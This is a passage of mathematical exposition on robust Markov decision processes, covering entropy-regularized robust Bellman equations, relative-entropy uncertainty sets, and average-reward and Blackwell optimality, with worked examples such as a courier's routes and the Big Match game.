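$$R_\tau(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}^{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})+\tau\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot\mid h_t))\big)\Big],$$

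where $h_t$ is the history up to time $t$ and the temperature $\tau>0$ sets the size of the bonus.

The discounted sum of these entropies is the discounted causal entropy. *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales* (2023) contrasts it with the entropy of whole trajectories, which is nonconvex to maximize even when the kernel is known. Trajectory entropy also counts the randomness of the transitions, so here the adversary could lower the bonus by making transitions predictable, and the adversary's objective would no longer be linear in the kernel.

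At each step, the sum of the expected reward and bonus is at most $r_{\max}+\tau\log|A|$ in absolute value. The tail bound therefore holds with this number in place of $r_{\max}$, as do the infinite-horizon results that follow from it. For $r_{\max}=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, reducing the error below 0.01 takes 66 steps without a bonus and 86 with $\tau=1$ and a thousand actions.

Since the bonus is never negative, every policy and every kernel satisfy

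$$R(\pi,P)\ \le\ R_\tau(\pi,P)\ \le\ R(\pi,P)+\frac{\tau\log|A|}{1-\gamma}.$$

The max-min and min-max values obey the same bounds for any uncertainty set. A policy that is optimal with the bonus guarantees a return within $\tau\log|A|/(1-\gamma)$ of the best the agent could guarantee without it. For two actions, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\tau=0.01$, the difference is at most about 0.07.

### The robust soft Bellman equation

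Suppose that action $a$ is worth $q(a)$. Which mixture of actions maximizes the expected value plus the bonus? The answer uses relative entropy, which measures how far a distribution $x$ is from a distribution $y$:

$$D(x\,\|\,y)=\sum_a x(a)\log\frac{x(a)}{y(a)}.$$

It is never negative, and it is 0 only if $x=y$. Let $\sigma(a)=e^{q(a)/\tau}/\sum_b e^{q(b)/\tau}$. Writing out $D(x\,\|\,\sigma)$ and rearranging gives

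$$\sum_a x(a)q(a)+\tau\mathcal{H}(x)=\tau\log\sum_a e^{q(a)/\tau}-\tau D(x\,\|\,\sigma).$$

Only the last term depends on $x$, so $\sigma$ is the unique best mixture. The best value, a log-sum-exp, is at least the largest $q(a)$ and exceeds it by at most $\tau\log|A|$. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this identity to derive the Bellman equation with an entropy bonus for a known kernel, and recovers the ordinary equation as $\tau$ goes to 0.

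With an sa-rectangular set, the adversary minimizes the value of every action separately. The bonus does not depend on the kernel, so it does not affect these minimizations. The robust soft Bellman equation is therefore

$$v(s)=\tau\log\sum_a\exp\big(m_v(s,a)/\tau\big),\qquad m_v(s,a)=\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')\big(r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\big).$$

The right-hand side is a contraction for the same reason that the operator without a bonus is, so the equation has exactly one solution $v^*_\tau$. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the corresponding result for known kernels.

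The duality proof also carries over. Under the kernel $P^*$ that combines the worst distributions for $v^*_\tau$, a step from $s$ has value at most $v^*_\tau(s)$, including the entropy bonus, whatever mixture of actions the agent uses. The stationary policy that uses $\sigma$ in every state guarantees at least $v^*_\tau(s)$ from each state $s$ against every kernel. Memory therefore does not help the agent, even if the uncertainty set is not convex.

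Mai and Jaillet (2021), in *Robust Entropy-regularized Markov Decision Processes*, proved this equation and strong duality for a Markov agent and a time-varying adversary. The argument with $P^*$ extends the result to agents with memory and to static and history-dependent adversaries. Their proof bounds the expected bonus per step by $\tau/e\approx0.37\,\tau$, which is too small because choosing uniformly between two actions gives a bonus of $0.69\,\tau$. Replacing this bound with $\tau\log|A|$ repairs the proof.

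The worst-case values of the courier's two routes, the motorway and the back roads, differ by $0.9\times(0.6-0.5)=0.09$, so the courier should take the motorway with probability $1/(1+e^{-0.09/\tau})$. The table gives the return this policy guarantees, excluding the bonus.

| Temperature $\tau$ | Probability of motorway | Guaranteed return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.84 |
| 0.01 | 0.9999 | 2.84 |
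| 0.1 | 0.71 | 2.71 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 2.62 |

### Linked choices and a unique optimal policy

When the adversary's choices for different actions are linked, its best response depends on the agent's mixture. The one-step problem in state $s$ is

$$\max_{x\in\Delta(A)}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\ \Big[\sum_a x(a)q_P(a)+\tau\mathcal{H}(x)\Big].$$

The expression is concave in $x$ and linear in $P$. If the set is closed, convex and s-rectangular, Sion's theorem therefore still allows max and min to change places. Solving the agent's problem first then gives

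$$v(s)=\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\ \tau\log\sum_a e^{q_P(a)/\tau},$$

where $q_P$ uses $v$ as the value of the next state.

One can also find the saddle point directly. Let $P^*$ attain this minimum, and let $x^*$ be the agent's best response to it. If the adversary moves from $P^*$ towards another kernel $P$ in the set, the log-sum-exp initially changes at the rate $\sum_a x^*(a)\big(q_P(a)-q_{P^*}(a)\big)$. This rate cannot be negative, because $P^*$ is a minimum and the convex set contains every kernel between $P^*$ and $P$. So no kernel in the set is worse for $x^*$ than $P^*$. Mai and Jaillet use this argument to prove optimality for compact convex sets, again with a Markov agent and a time-varying adversary. As before, the saddle point extends the result to the other pairings.

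As a function of $x$, the worst case over kernels is a minimum of linear functions plus a strictly concave entropy term, so it has a unique maximum in every state. Exactly one stationary policy is therefore optimal from every starting state. This policy gives every action a positive probability, because the entropy gained by giving an unused action a small enough probability outweighs any loss of reward.

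The bonus does not always change the agent's behaviour. In the roadworks example, with the road crew choosing $t$ between 0 and 1, the courier takes the motorway with probability 5/8. At $t=1/2$ both routes are equally good, so a courier who knew $t$ and received a bonus would toss a fair coin. The adversary therefore shifts $t$ to $1/2+0.71\,\tau$, which makes the courier's best response to take the motorway with probability 5/8 again. $t$ reaches its limit of 1 when $\tau$ is about 0.70, and above that the courier's mixture moves towards a fair coin.

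An entropy bonus also makes the policy less sensitive to errors. Without one, a tiny error in the values can switch the agent to a different action. Mai and Jaillet show that if the values are accurate to within $\varepsilon$ and the adversary's minimization to within $\xi$, every action probability is accurate to within $e^{2(\varepsilon+\xi)/\tau}-1$. For a combined error of 0.001, this bound is about 0.02 when $\tau=0.1$, but when $\tau=0.001$ it exceeds 1 and is uninformative, since two probabilities never differ by more than 1.

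### Entropy does not replace convexity

The entropy bonus makes the agent's problem strictly concave, but it doesn't fill gaps in the adversary's set. In the linked example with $\gamma=0.9$ and $p$ equal to 0 or 1, memory raises the guarantee by 1.92 without the bonus. The bonus adds between 0 and $6.93\,\tau$ to any policy's return, so memory must still help when $\tau$ is below about 0.27.

In fact it helps at every temperature. After the first trip the agent knows $p$, and it can then play the better action with probability $1/(1+e^{-\gamma/\tau})$. Compared with tossing a fair coin forever, this raises the guarantee by

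$$\frac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma^2}\,\tau\log\cosh\frac{\gamma}{2\tau},$$

which is always positive. The gain is 1.62 for $\tau=0.1$, 1.16 for $\tau=0.27$ and 0.42 for $\tau=1$. It shrinks because a high temperature makes the agent randomize even when it knows which action is better.

If the adversary can change the kernel over time, a stationary policy is again optimal, even for a non-convex s-rectangular set. A time-varying adversary can respond to the agent's average mixture over the histories that lead to the current state. Because entropy is concave, the entropy of this average is at least the average of the entropies, so the agent cannot increase its bonus by varying its mixture with the history.

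### Where the bonus has no bound

With a continuum of actions, the policy is a density $f$, and the usual bonus is the differential entropy $-\int f(a)\log f(a)\,da$. If the actions form an interval of length $L$, this entropy is at most $\log L$ but has no lower bound, because a uniform density on a subinterval of width $w$ has entropy $\log w$, which tends to $-\infty$ as $w$ shrinks to 0.

The tail bound then fails for some policies. Suppose that at step $t$ the agent uses a uniform density on an interval of width $\exp(-\gamma^{-t})$. Its discounted bonus is $-\tau$ at every step, so its return is finite over any finite horizon but $-\infty$ over the infinite horizon. The max-min value still converges as the horizon grows, because the agent can switch to the uniform density on the whole interval after the last step of the finite problem. Allowing only densities between two positive constants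 gives a single tail bound for all permitted policies. If rewards are bounded and the constants are far enough apart, this restriction does not lower the agent's optimal value, because the optimal density is proportional to $e^{q(a)/\tau}$ and $q$ is bounded.

If the actions range over all real numbers, differential entropy has no upper bound. With bounded rewards, the agent can raise its bonus without limit by spreading its actions over longer and longer intervals, so even a one-step problem has no finite value. A penalty that grows with the size of the action can prevent this. With a penalty of $a^2$, for example, the integral of $e^{-a^2/\tau}$ is finite, so the one-step problem has a solution.

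Differential entropy also depends on the units, so measuring a movement in centimetres instead of metres adds $\log 100\approx4.6$ to it. One can avoid this by choosing a reference distribution $\nu$ over the actions and using $-\tau D(f\,\|\,\nu)$ as the bonus. The log-sum-exp becomes $\tau\log\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\nu}[e^{q(a)/\tau}]$, which lies between the average and the maximum of $q$. It converges to the maximum as $\tau$ goes to 0 if $q$ is continuous and $\nu$ covers the whole action set, but the error can shrink more slowly than $\tau$. For example, if $q(a)=-a$ and $\nu$ is uniform on $[0,1]$, the error is about $\tau\log(1/\tau)$, or 0.046 for $\tau=0.01$.

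*Distributionally Robust Deep Q-learning* (Lu, Sester and Zhang, 2025) uses such a reference distribution to extend its robust Bellman operators to compact continuous action sets. The adversary is time-varying and sees the current action before picking a distribution, and the agent is Markov.

Undiscounted sums cause trouble even with finitely many actions, since the agent can collect the bonus forever. Suppose it can stay in a state or leave it, and it earns 1 when it leaves. Without discounting, the soft Bellman equation is

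$$v=\tau\log\big(e^{v/\tau}+e^{1/\tau}\big),$$

which has no solution, because the right-hand side is always larger than $v$. If the agent leaves with a small probability $\delta$ at each step, its total expected bonus is about $\tau(1+\log(1/\delta))$. This grows without limit as $\delta$ shrinks, although every one of these policies eventually leaves.

A fixed horizon or discounting makes the value finite again. So does a cost per step that exceeds $\tau\log|A|$, because each extra step then adds more cost than entropy bonus. Another option is to require that the process end within a fixed number of steps with at least a fixed positive probability under every policy and kernel. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games* (2024) notes the difficulty of extending causal entropy to an infinite horizon and uses discounting. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*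 (2022) likewise requires $\gamma<1$ for soft value iteration to converge to a unique value. Both papers assume known kernels and no adversary.

### Relative entropy as a limit on the adversary

Relative entropy can also restrain the adversary. Let $\hat P$ be an estimated kernel. For every state and action, the adversary may choose any distribution in the ball

$$\mathcal{P}_{s,a}=\big\{p:\ D\big(p\,\|\,\hat P(s,a,\cdot)\big)\le\beta\big\}.$$

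The ball is convex because $D$ is convex in $p$. It is also closed, so it is compact when there are finitely many states. Each state-action pair has its own ball, so the uncertainty set is sa-rectangular. A stationary deterministic policy is therefore optimal without an entropy bonus, and the mixture $\sigma$ is optimal with one.

Suppose the courier estimates that each route is on time with probability 0.75. The adversary can lower this probability to 0.6, the worst case for the motorway, with a radius of 0.054, and to 0.5, the worst case for the back roads, with a radius of 0.144.

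The order of the two distributions in the divergence determines which transitions the adversary can add or remove. With $D(p\,\|\,\hat p)\le\beta$, it can never add a transition whose estimated probability is zero, but it can remove an unlikely one if $\beta$ is large enough. Likelihood regions limit $D(\hat p\,\|\,p)$ instead, so the adversary can add transitions that are absent from the data but cannot remove any observed ones.

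Finding the worst distribution in a single ball only requires a search over one number. Mai and Jaillet show that the problem remains solvable in polynomial time with several relative-entropy limits on the same distribution. When the agent has an entropy bonus and actions are linked, the adversary must minimize a sum of exponentials, which also takes polynomial time but appears to rule out the one-number search. Ho and colleagues' fast methods cover relative-entropy budgets for linked actions, but without an entropy bonus for the agent.

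### A penalty in place of a limit

Instead of a limit, one can make the adversary pay $\lambda D(p\,\|\,\hat p)$ for each deviation, where $\lambda>0$ is a price. If the next state $s'$ is worth $u(s')$, the identity that gave the agent's best mixture now gives, with the signs reversed,

$$\min_p\Big[\sum_{s'}p(s')u(s')+\lambda D(p\,\|\,\hat p)\Big]=-\lambda\log\sum_{s'}\hat p(s')\,e^{-u(s')/\lambda}.$$

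The worst distribution is proportional to $\hat p(s')\,e^{-u(s')/\lambda}$, so it shifts probability towards states with low $u$. Suppose a parcel arrives on time with estimated probability 0.75, and arriving on time is worth 1 and arriving late is worth 0. With $\lambda=1$, the adversary lowers the probability to 0.52 and the penalty adds 0.12, so the penalized value is 0.64. As $\lambda$ grows, this value approaches the ordinary average of 0.75. As $\lambda$ goes to 0, it approaches the value of the worst outcome that $\hat p$ allows, which is 0.

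The penalty has no upper bound. But the adversary can choose $\hat p$ with no penalty, so it never gains by incurring a penalty larger than the difference in value between the best and worst next states. We can therefore restrict its choices to a ball without changing the value, and the infinite-horizon arguments apply again. In the Bellman equation, the penalized value of each action, computed with $u(s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')$, replaces $m_v(s,a)$. The Bellman operator remains a contraction, and a stationary policy is again optimal.

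Lu and colleagues use a related exponential formula for balls in the Sinkhorn distance, which combines relative entropy with the transport cost between states. The formula maximizes an expression containing an average over next states, with a Lagrange multiplier as the variable. Their algorithm estimates the average from one observed next state and then maximizes, which generally overestimates the maximum. The learned values can therefore be less pessimistic than the true robust values.

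### One budget for a whole trajectory

Now suppose a single limit applies to the adversary's expected discounted relative entropy over the whole trajectory. The more the adversary uses in one state, the less it can use in the others. The set of allowed kernels is therefore not a product set, even though the adversary still chooses a distribution for every state and action.

Suppose two deliveries each have an estimated probability of 0.75 of being on time, with no discounting. If the adversary has a budget of 0.054 for each delivery, it lowers both probabilities to 0.6, and the expected number of on-time deliveries is 1.20. If it has 0.054 in total, it does the most harm by splitting the budget equally, which lowers both probabilities only to about 0.645, and the expected number is 1.29.

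The set is not rectangular, but a stationary policy can still be optimal if the adversary's choices may depend on the history. For a fixed policy, the expected return is linear in the distribution over trajectories, and the budget is a convex constraint on that distribution. By convex duality, the worst return within the budget $\beta$ equals the maximum over $\lambda\ge0$ of the worst penalized return minus $\lambda\beta$, so the agent can maximize over its policy and $\lambda$ together. For each $\lambda$, some stationary deterministic policy is best, and the policy for the best $\lambda$ is optimal. But the best $\lambda$ depends on where the agent starts, so there may be no single policy that is optimal for every start.

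This argument assumes that the budget limits the adversary only on average across trajectories. If the budget limits the adversary on every trajectory, the best action can depend on how much of the budget is left, as it did for the contractor facing an adversary limited to one deviation.

### Which adversaries an entropy bonus guards against

Researchers have often observed that policies trained with an entropy bonus cope well with unexpected changes. For changes in the reward there is an exact explanation. In each state, let an adversary replace the rewards $r(a)$ by any $\tilde r(a)$ with

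$$\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a e^{(r(a)-\tilde r(a))/\tau}\le1.$$

By the same identity as before, the worst expected reward for a mixture $x$ is

$$\sum_a x(a)r(a)+\tau\mathcal{H}(x)-\tau\log|A|.$$

The last term is the same for every policy, so maximizing reward plus entropy is the same as guarding against this adversary. The adversary's choices are linked within each state. With two actions and $\tau=1$, it can lower one reward by 0.5 only if it raises the other by at least 1.05. If the agent always plays one action, the adversary can lower that action's reward and raise only the reward the agent never collects, which is why the agent randomizes. *Discrete Compositional Generation via General Soft Operators and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a more general version of this equivalence for convex penalties on the policy. Its adversary changes rewards separately in every state but cannot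 change the transition kernel.

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, gave their reward adversary one budget for the expected change over a whole trajectory, so the rewards it may choose depend on the policy. They also found that a higher temperature $\tau$ shrinks the set of rewards against which the agent is robust, whereas Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, found that the set grows for a related bonus. The difference comes from the constant $\tau\log|A|$. The set contains the original reward and widens as $\tau$ rises if the constant is included, but otherwise it excludes the original reward and contains only rewards at least as high.

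For changes in the kernel, Eysenbach and Levine offer only a lower bound. It applies to positive rewards and episodes of $N$ steps, and the adversary may change the kernel at each step within an average budget $\varepsilon$ that again depends on the policy. Their argument gives

$$\min_{P'}\mathbb{E}^{\pi,P'}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]\ \ge\ N\exp\Big(\mathbb{E}^{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_t\tfrac1N\log r_t+\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))+\mathcal{H}(P(s_t,a_t,\cdot))\Big]-\varepsilon\Big).$$

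The agent must therefore train on the logarithm of the reward plus the entropy of the transitions, instead of the reward it is meant to maximize. The published inequality omits the $-\varepsilon$ and adds the entropy bonus to the left side, and it is false in that form. For a single step with a reward of 1 in every case, two equally likely actions and two equally likely next states, the left side is 1.69 for every kernel the adversary could choose, while the right side is 4. Ashlag and colleagues include the budget in their bound, which concerns the entropy of the states the agent visits.

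They also prove that no such bonus can exactly reproduce robustness to kernels. Suppose that for every reward function, the worst-case return over some set of kernels equalled the ordinary return plus a term that depends only on the policy and the estimated kernel. If all rewards are 0, the return is 0 under every kernel, so the term must be 0, and it must stay 0 for all other rewards because it does not depend on them. A bonus that captures uncertainty about transitions must therefore depend on the rewards, and entropy does not.

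The experiments are more favourable. Eysenbach and Levine trained simulated robots to put a peg in a hole and then searched for the most harmful shift of the hole. With shifts of 1.5 and 2 centimetres, only the policy trained with an entropy bonus succeeded. With larger shifts, both policies failed. The policy trained with the bonus had learned many routes to the hole, while the ordinary policy always took the same one. In the maze experiments of Ashlag and colleagues, a bonus for action entropy worked slightly better than one for state entropy against small scattered obstacles, but clearly worse against a large wall. Their state-entropy agents also received some action entropy to stabilize training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of state entropy.

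The courier's problem shows why the outcome depends on the adversary. If each route has an estimated 0.75 probability of being on time, an agent that maximizes reward plus entropy under this estimate chooses between them by tossing a fair coin, at any temperature. Against the adversary with separate intervals for the two routes, tossing the coin guarantees less than always taking the motorway. Against the road crew, it guarantees 3.32, more than the motorway's 2.84 but less than the robust mixture's 3.55.

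## Average reward and discount factors close to one

The infinite-horizon results so far have relied on discounting, which is not always natural. A warehouse or a queue may run for years, and its owner may have no reason to value the thousandth step less than the first. The usual alternative is to maximize the long-run average reward,

$$R_{\text{avg}}(\pi,P)=\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big].$$

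For a stationary policy and a fixed kernel, this limit exists and equals the limit of $(1-\gamma)R(\pi,P)$ as $\gamma$ goes to 1. The factor $1-\gamma$ turns the discounted total into a weighted average of the rewards. A courier who always takes the motorway, and is on time with probability 0.6, earns 0.6 on average per two-step trip, or 0.3 per step. For $\gamma=0.9$, the discounted return is 2.84, so the weighted average is 0.284.

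The average reward of a policy with memory may not converge. For example, if one action gives a reward of 1 and another gives 0, an agent can alternate between them in blocks, each ten times as long as the last. Its average reward then keeps swinging between about 0.09 and 0.91. In *Beyond discounted returns*, Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille (2023) use the upper limit of the average in such cases. They show that for sa-rectangular sets, the other common conventions give the same optimal values, and one policy is optimal under all of them.

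### What the proofs lose without discounting

With $\gamma=1$, the robust Bellman operator satisfies $T(v+c)=Tv+c$. It leaves the distance between $v$ and $v+c$ unchanged, so it is not a contraction and need not have a fixed point.

The uniform tail bound also disappears. In the weighted average $(1-\gamma)R$, the rewards from step $H$ onwards have a total weight of $\gamma^H$, which falls below 0.01 after 459 steps for $\gamma=0.99$ and after 4,603 steps for $\gamma=0.999$. In the long-run average, these rewards have all the weight, however large $H$ is.

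The average reward can also jump when a probability reaches zero. Suppose a process leaves its initial state with probability $p$ per step, as in the leaving-time example, but earns 0 before leaving and 1 at every step afterward. Its average reward is 1 for every positive $p$ and 0 for $p=0$.

Such a jump can leave the adversary without a worst kernel, even if its set of kernels is closed, convex and sa-rectangular. In an example by Grand-Clément and colleagues, the agent has only one action. The adversary picks the probability $\alpha$ of leaving the initial state and the probability $\beta$ of moving from there to a state that pays $-1$ forever, subject to $\beta\le\alpha(1-\alpha)$. The process moves to a state that pays 0 forever with probability $\alpha-\beta$. Staying in the initial state also pays 0.

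If $\alpha>0$, the process ends in the bad state with probability $\beta/\alpha$, which is at most $1-\alpha$. The adversary can therefore bring the average arbitrarily close to $-1$ by making $\alpha$ small but positive. If $\alpha=0$, however, the process never leaves and the average is 0. The infimum is therefore $-1$, and no kernel attains it.

With discounting, a worst kernel exists. For $\gamma=0.99$ it has $\alpha=1/11$ and the weighted average is $-0.82$. For $\gamma=0.9999$ it has $\alpha=1/101$ and the weighted average is $-0.98$. As $\gamma$ goes to 1, these worst kernels converge to the one that never leaves, which is the best kernel for the agent.

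Every stationary policy has a worst kernel if the sa-rectangular set is a polytope. The same is true if the set is closed and every combination of a stationary policy and a kernel leads to a single group of states that the process keeps visiting.

### Separate choices for every action

Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that for every closed sa-rectangular uncertainty set, some stationary deterministic policy maximizes the worst-case average reward among all history-dependent policies, even when no transition kernel attains the worst case.

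Suppose first that the adversary has finitely many options for each state-action pair. The problem is then a game in which two players take turns. Liggett and Lippman showed in 1969 that both players in such a game have optimal strategies that are stationary and deterministic, and it follows by weak duality that memory gives no advantage.

For a general closed set $\mathcal{P}$, we choose for each stationary deterministic policy a kernel that brings the policy's average reward within $\varepsilon$ of its infimum over $\mathcal{P}$. There are finitely many such policies, so we choose finitely many kernels. For each state-action pair, we keep only the distributions that these kernels use. This gives a finite sa-rectangular set inside $\mathcal{P}$, so the theorem about finite games applies to it. Restricting the adversary to this set lowers no policy's guarantee, and it raises the guarantee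 of a stationary deterministic policy by at most $\varepsilon$. Therefore, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, a policy with memory can beat the best stationary deterministic one by at most $\varepsilon$ over $\mathcal{P}$. The published proof uses the convex hulls of the finite sets, which may not lie inside a non-convex $\mathcal{P}$, but the finite sets are enough.

Swapping the max and min also leaves the value unchanged, although the minimum may be only an infimum. An adversary that remembers the whole history can do no more harm than a static one.

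### A game without a best policy

When the adversary's choices for different actions are linked, the agent may have no optimal policy, even if the uncertainty set is convex. One example in *Beyond discounted returns* works like a snowball fight. The agent starts out hidden, and the adversary has one snowball. At each step the agent runs or stays hidden, and the adversary throws with a fixed probability $\theta$. If the agent runs during a throw, it is hit and earns 0 forever. If it runs when there is no throw, it gets home and earns 1 at every later step. It also gets home if the adversary throws while it is hidden, because the snowball is then gone. If the agent stays hidden and the adversary doesn't throw, the agent earns 0 and the situation repeats.

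An agent that runs with probability $x$ at each step is eventually hit with probability

$$\frac{x\theta}{x+(1-x)\theta}\le x.$$

Running with probability 0.01 therefore guarantees an average of 0.99, and a smaller positive $x$ guarantees even more. But an agent that never runs guarantees only 0, because the adversary can choose never to throw. The max-min value is 1, and no policy attains it, even with memory, because if a policy ever runs with positive probability, the agent has some chance of being hit under $\theta=1/2$.

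With discounting, the best probability of running is 0.091 for $\gamma=0.99$ and 0.0099 for $\gamma=0.9999$. These policies converge to the policy that never runs.

### The Big Match

Stationary policies can come arbitrarily close to the optimum in the snowball fight, but they all fail completely in the Big Match, a game that Gillette introduced in 1957.

In each round, the agent bets on a coin that lands heads with probability $p$, which the adversary has chosen. A bet on heads earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and another round of betting follows. If the agent bets on tails, the betting ends, and the agent receives the result of that bet, 1 or 0, in every round from then on. The table gives the average reward per round.

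| Policy | $p=0$ | $p=1/2$ | $p=1$ | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always heads | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Tails with probability 1/100 in every round | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair choice in the first round, then always heads | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

If the coin always lands heads, a stationary policy that sometimes bets on tails will eventually do so and earn nothing from then on. A stationary policy that never bets on tails earns nothing if the coin always lands tails. The Markov policy in the last row guarantees 1/2, because it earns $1-p$ or $p$ with equal probability. No policy can guarantee more, since every bet wins with probability 1/2 when $p=1/2$.

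The uncertainty set is s-rectangular and convex if each bet leads to a state that records its result, and that state leads back to a single betting state unless the game has ended. The published model instead uses two copies of the betting state to record the last result. An s-rectangular adversary could use a different $p$ in each copy, which would reduce the Markov policy's guarantee to 1/4.

The Big Match also shows that a policy that is optimal for a discount factor close to one can do badly on the long-run average. For $\gamma=0.99$ per round, the stationary policy that bets on tails with probability 1/101 is optimal. Its discounted average reward is at least 1/2, but its worst-case long-run average is 0.

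The Markov policy relies on the adversary being static. An adversary that can change its choice over time can make the coin land heads in the first round and tails in all later ones, so that this policy earns nothing. Against a history-dependent adversary, Markov policies guarantee only 0, but Blackwell and Ferguson proved in 1968 that an agent that uses the coin's past outcomes can guarantee any amount below 1/2.

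### Blackwell optimality

The average reward ignores early rewards, so a policy that wastes the first thousand has the same average as one that collects them, if the two policies earn the same rewards afterwards. This is a drawback in medicine, for example, where a doctor cares about the patient's condition now as well as in the long run. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor above some $\gamma_0<1$. This criterion takes early rewards into account without requiring an exact discount factor.

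For a known kernel, there is always a stationary deterministic policy that is optimal for all discount factors $\gamma$ close enough to one. The return of each stationary deterministic policy is a ratio of two polynomials in $\gamma$, so the returns of any two policies either coincide or cross only finitely often. After the last crossing, the same policy remains best as $\gamma$ approaches one.

In the robust problem, the crossings may never stop, even for a convex sa-rectangular set. In the example with $\beta\le\alpha(1-\alpha)$, the worst kernel moves along the boundary of the set towards $\alpha=0$ as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Grand-Clément and colleagues give the agent two actions whose sets have slightly different boundaries, which cross infinitely often near $\alpha=0$. The better action therefore keeps changing, so no policy is Blackwell optimal.

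A policy is $\varepsilon$-Blackwell optimal if its worst-case weighted average is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible for all $\gamma$ close enough to 1. For every closed sa-rectangular set, there is a single stationary deterministic policy that is $\varepsilon$-Blackwell optimal for all $\varepsilon>0$. A stationary deterministic policy has this property if and only if it is average-optimal. For all $\gamma$ close enough to 1, every stationary deterministic policy that is optimal for the discounted problem is also average-optimal.

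An exactly Blackwell optimal policy does exist if the uncertainty set is definable, which roughly means that it can be described with polynomials and exponentials. Definable sets include balls based on the usual norms, relative entropy and the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must move between states and how far. Values computed from definable sets cannot oscillate forever as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so one policy stays optimal for all $\gamma$ close enough to 1.

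That policy is hard to find. For polytopes, an explicit bound on the required discount factor is known, but it is too close to 1 to be useful even in very small problems. For definable sa-rectangular sets, Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that the values from undiscounted value iteration, divided by the number of updates, converge to the optimal average reward, but they could not establish how fast. At the time of their paper, no polynomial-time algorithm was known for the corresponding turn-based games, which Gillette had introduced more than six decades earlier.

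For s-rectangular sets, Blackwell optimal policies can fail to exist in much simpler cases. Suppose the agent makes one decision and the adversary picks $p$ from $[0,1]$. With probability $p$, action $a_1$ gives a reward of 1 at every step, and otherwise it gives no reward. With probability $p$, action $a_2$ gives a reward of 1 at the first step only, and otherwise it gives a reward of 1 at every step after the first. For $\gamma\ge1/2$, the only optimal policy plays $a_1$ with probability $1-1/(2\gamma)$, which is 0.444 for $\gamma=0.9$ and 0.495 for $\gamma=0.99$. Because this probability changes with $\gamma$, no policy is optimal for two different discount factors in this range.

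A policy that chooses by flipping a fair coin has a guaranteed discounted return exactly 1/2 below the optimum for every such $\gamma$, so its weighted average is only $(1-\gamma)/2$ too low. This policy is average-optimal, and $\varepsilon$-Blackwell optimal for every $\varepsilon>0$.

### How much the agent must remember against a static adversary

Approximately Blackwell optimal policies exist in every finite stochastic game, but they can depend on the opponent's past moves in complicated ways. In *Playing against a stationary opponent*, Grand-Clément and Vieille (2025) ask how simple these policies can be if the opponent is static. In the Big Match, a Markov policy is enough, because the one in the table guarantees a weighted average of exactly 1/2 for every $\gamma$.

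In a variant of the game, the adversary can call off any round with a fixed probability $q$. If it does, the agent earns 1/2 regardless of its bet, and the game continues. A single chance of betting on tails in the first round is no longer enough, because the adversary can call off half the rounds and make the coin land tails in the others, which lowers the guarantee to 7/16.

The agent can restore it by betting on tails for a random number of rounds. At the start of every round, it switches permanently to heads with probability 1/2, and until it has switched it bets on tails. It therefore plans $k$ bets on tails with probability $2^{-(k+1)}$. The game continues forever only if the adversary calls off all those rounds, which has probability

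$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}2^{-(k+1)}q^k=\frac1{2-q}.$$

Suppose the coin always lands tails when the adversary allows a toss. The agent's average is 1 if the game ends and $q/2$ if it does not, so its expected average is

$$1-\frac1{2-q}+\frac1{2-q}\cdot\frac q2=\frac12.$$

If the coin always lands heads, the expected average is also 1/2, and so it is for every mixture of the two.

This policy only has to remember whether it has already switched, but no Markov policy can reproduce its behavior. A Markov policy randomizes independently in each round, so the variance of its number of planned bets on tails cannot exceed the mean. For the policy that switches, the mean is 1 and the variance is 2. Grand-Clément and Vieille prove that Markov policies cannot even come arbitrarily close to the required guarantee.

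For each $\varepsilon>0$, a policy with two such phases is $\varepsilon$-Blackwell optimal in a class of games in which the process can end only if both players choose from particular lists of actions. But in one game outside this class, the agent must watch the adversary's moves, so a simple policy is not always good enough even against a static adversary.

### A Bellman equation for the average

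The Big Match and the snowball fight both contain states that the process can never leave, so one early event can determine all later rewards. Wang and Si (2025), in *Bellman Optimality of Average-Reward Robust Markov Decision Processes with a Constant Gain*, study problems in which the best guaranteed average, the gain, is the same from every state. For rewards that depend only on the state and action, and an s-rectangular set, they use the equation

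$$u(s)+\alpha=\max_{x}\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\sum_a x(a)\Big(r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,u(s')\Big).$$

The number $\alpha$ is the gain, and $u(s)$ measures how much better or worse than average it is to start in $s$.

Given a solution, the argument does not need a contraction. Let $D$ be the difference between the largest and smallest values of $u$, and let $\pi$ be a stationary policy that attains the maximum in every state. At each step, the expected reward of $\pi$ is at least $\alpha$ plus the value of $u$ at the current state minus its expected value at the next state. Over $n$ steps, the intermediate values of $u$ cancel, so the expected total reward is at least $n\alpha-D$. Dividing by $n$ and letting $n$ grow shows that $\pi$ guarantees a long-run average of $\alpha$, even against a history-dependent adversary.

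By the same calculation, an adversary that knows the agent's mixture at each step can hold the total to about $n\alpha+D$. The table gives the resulting max-min values.

| Agent | Static adversary | History-dependent adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary | $\alpha$ | $\alpha$ |
| History-dependent | At least $\alpha$ | $\alpha$ |

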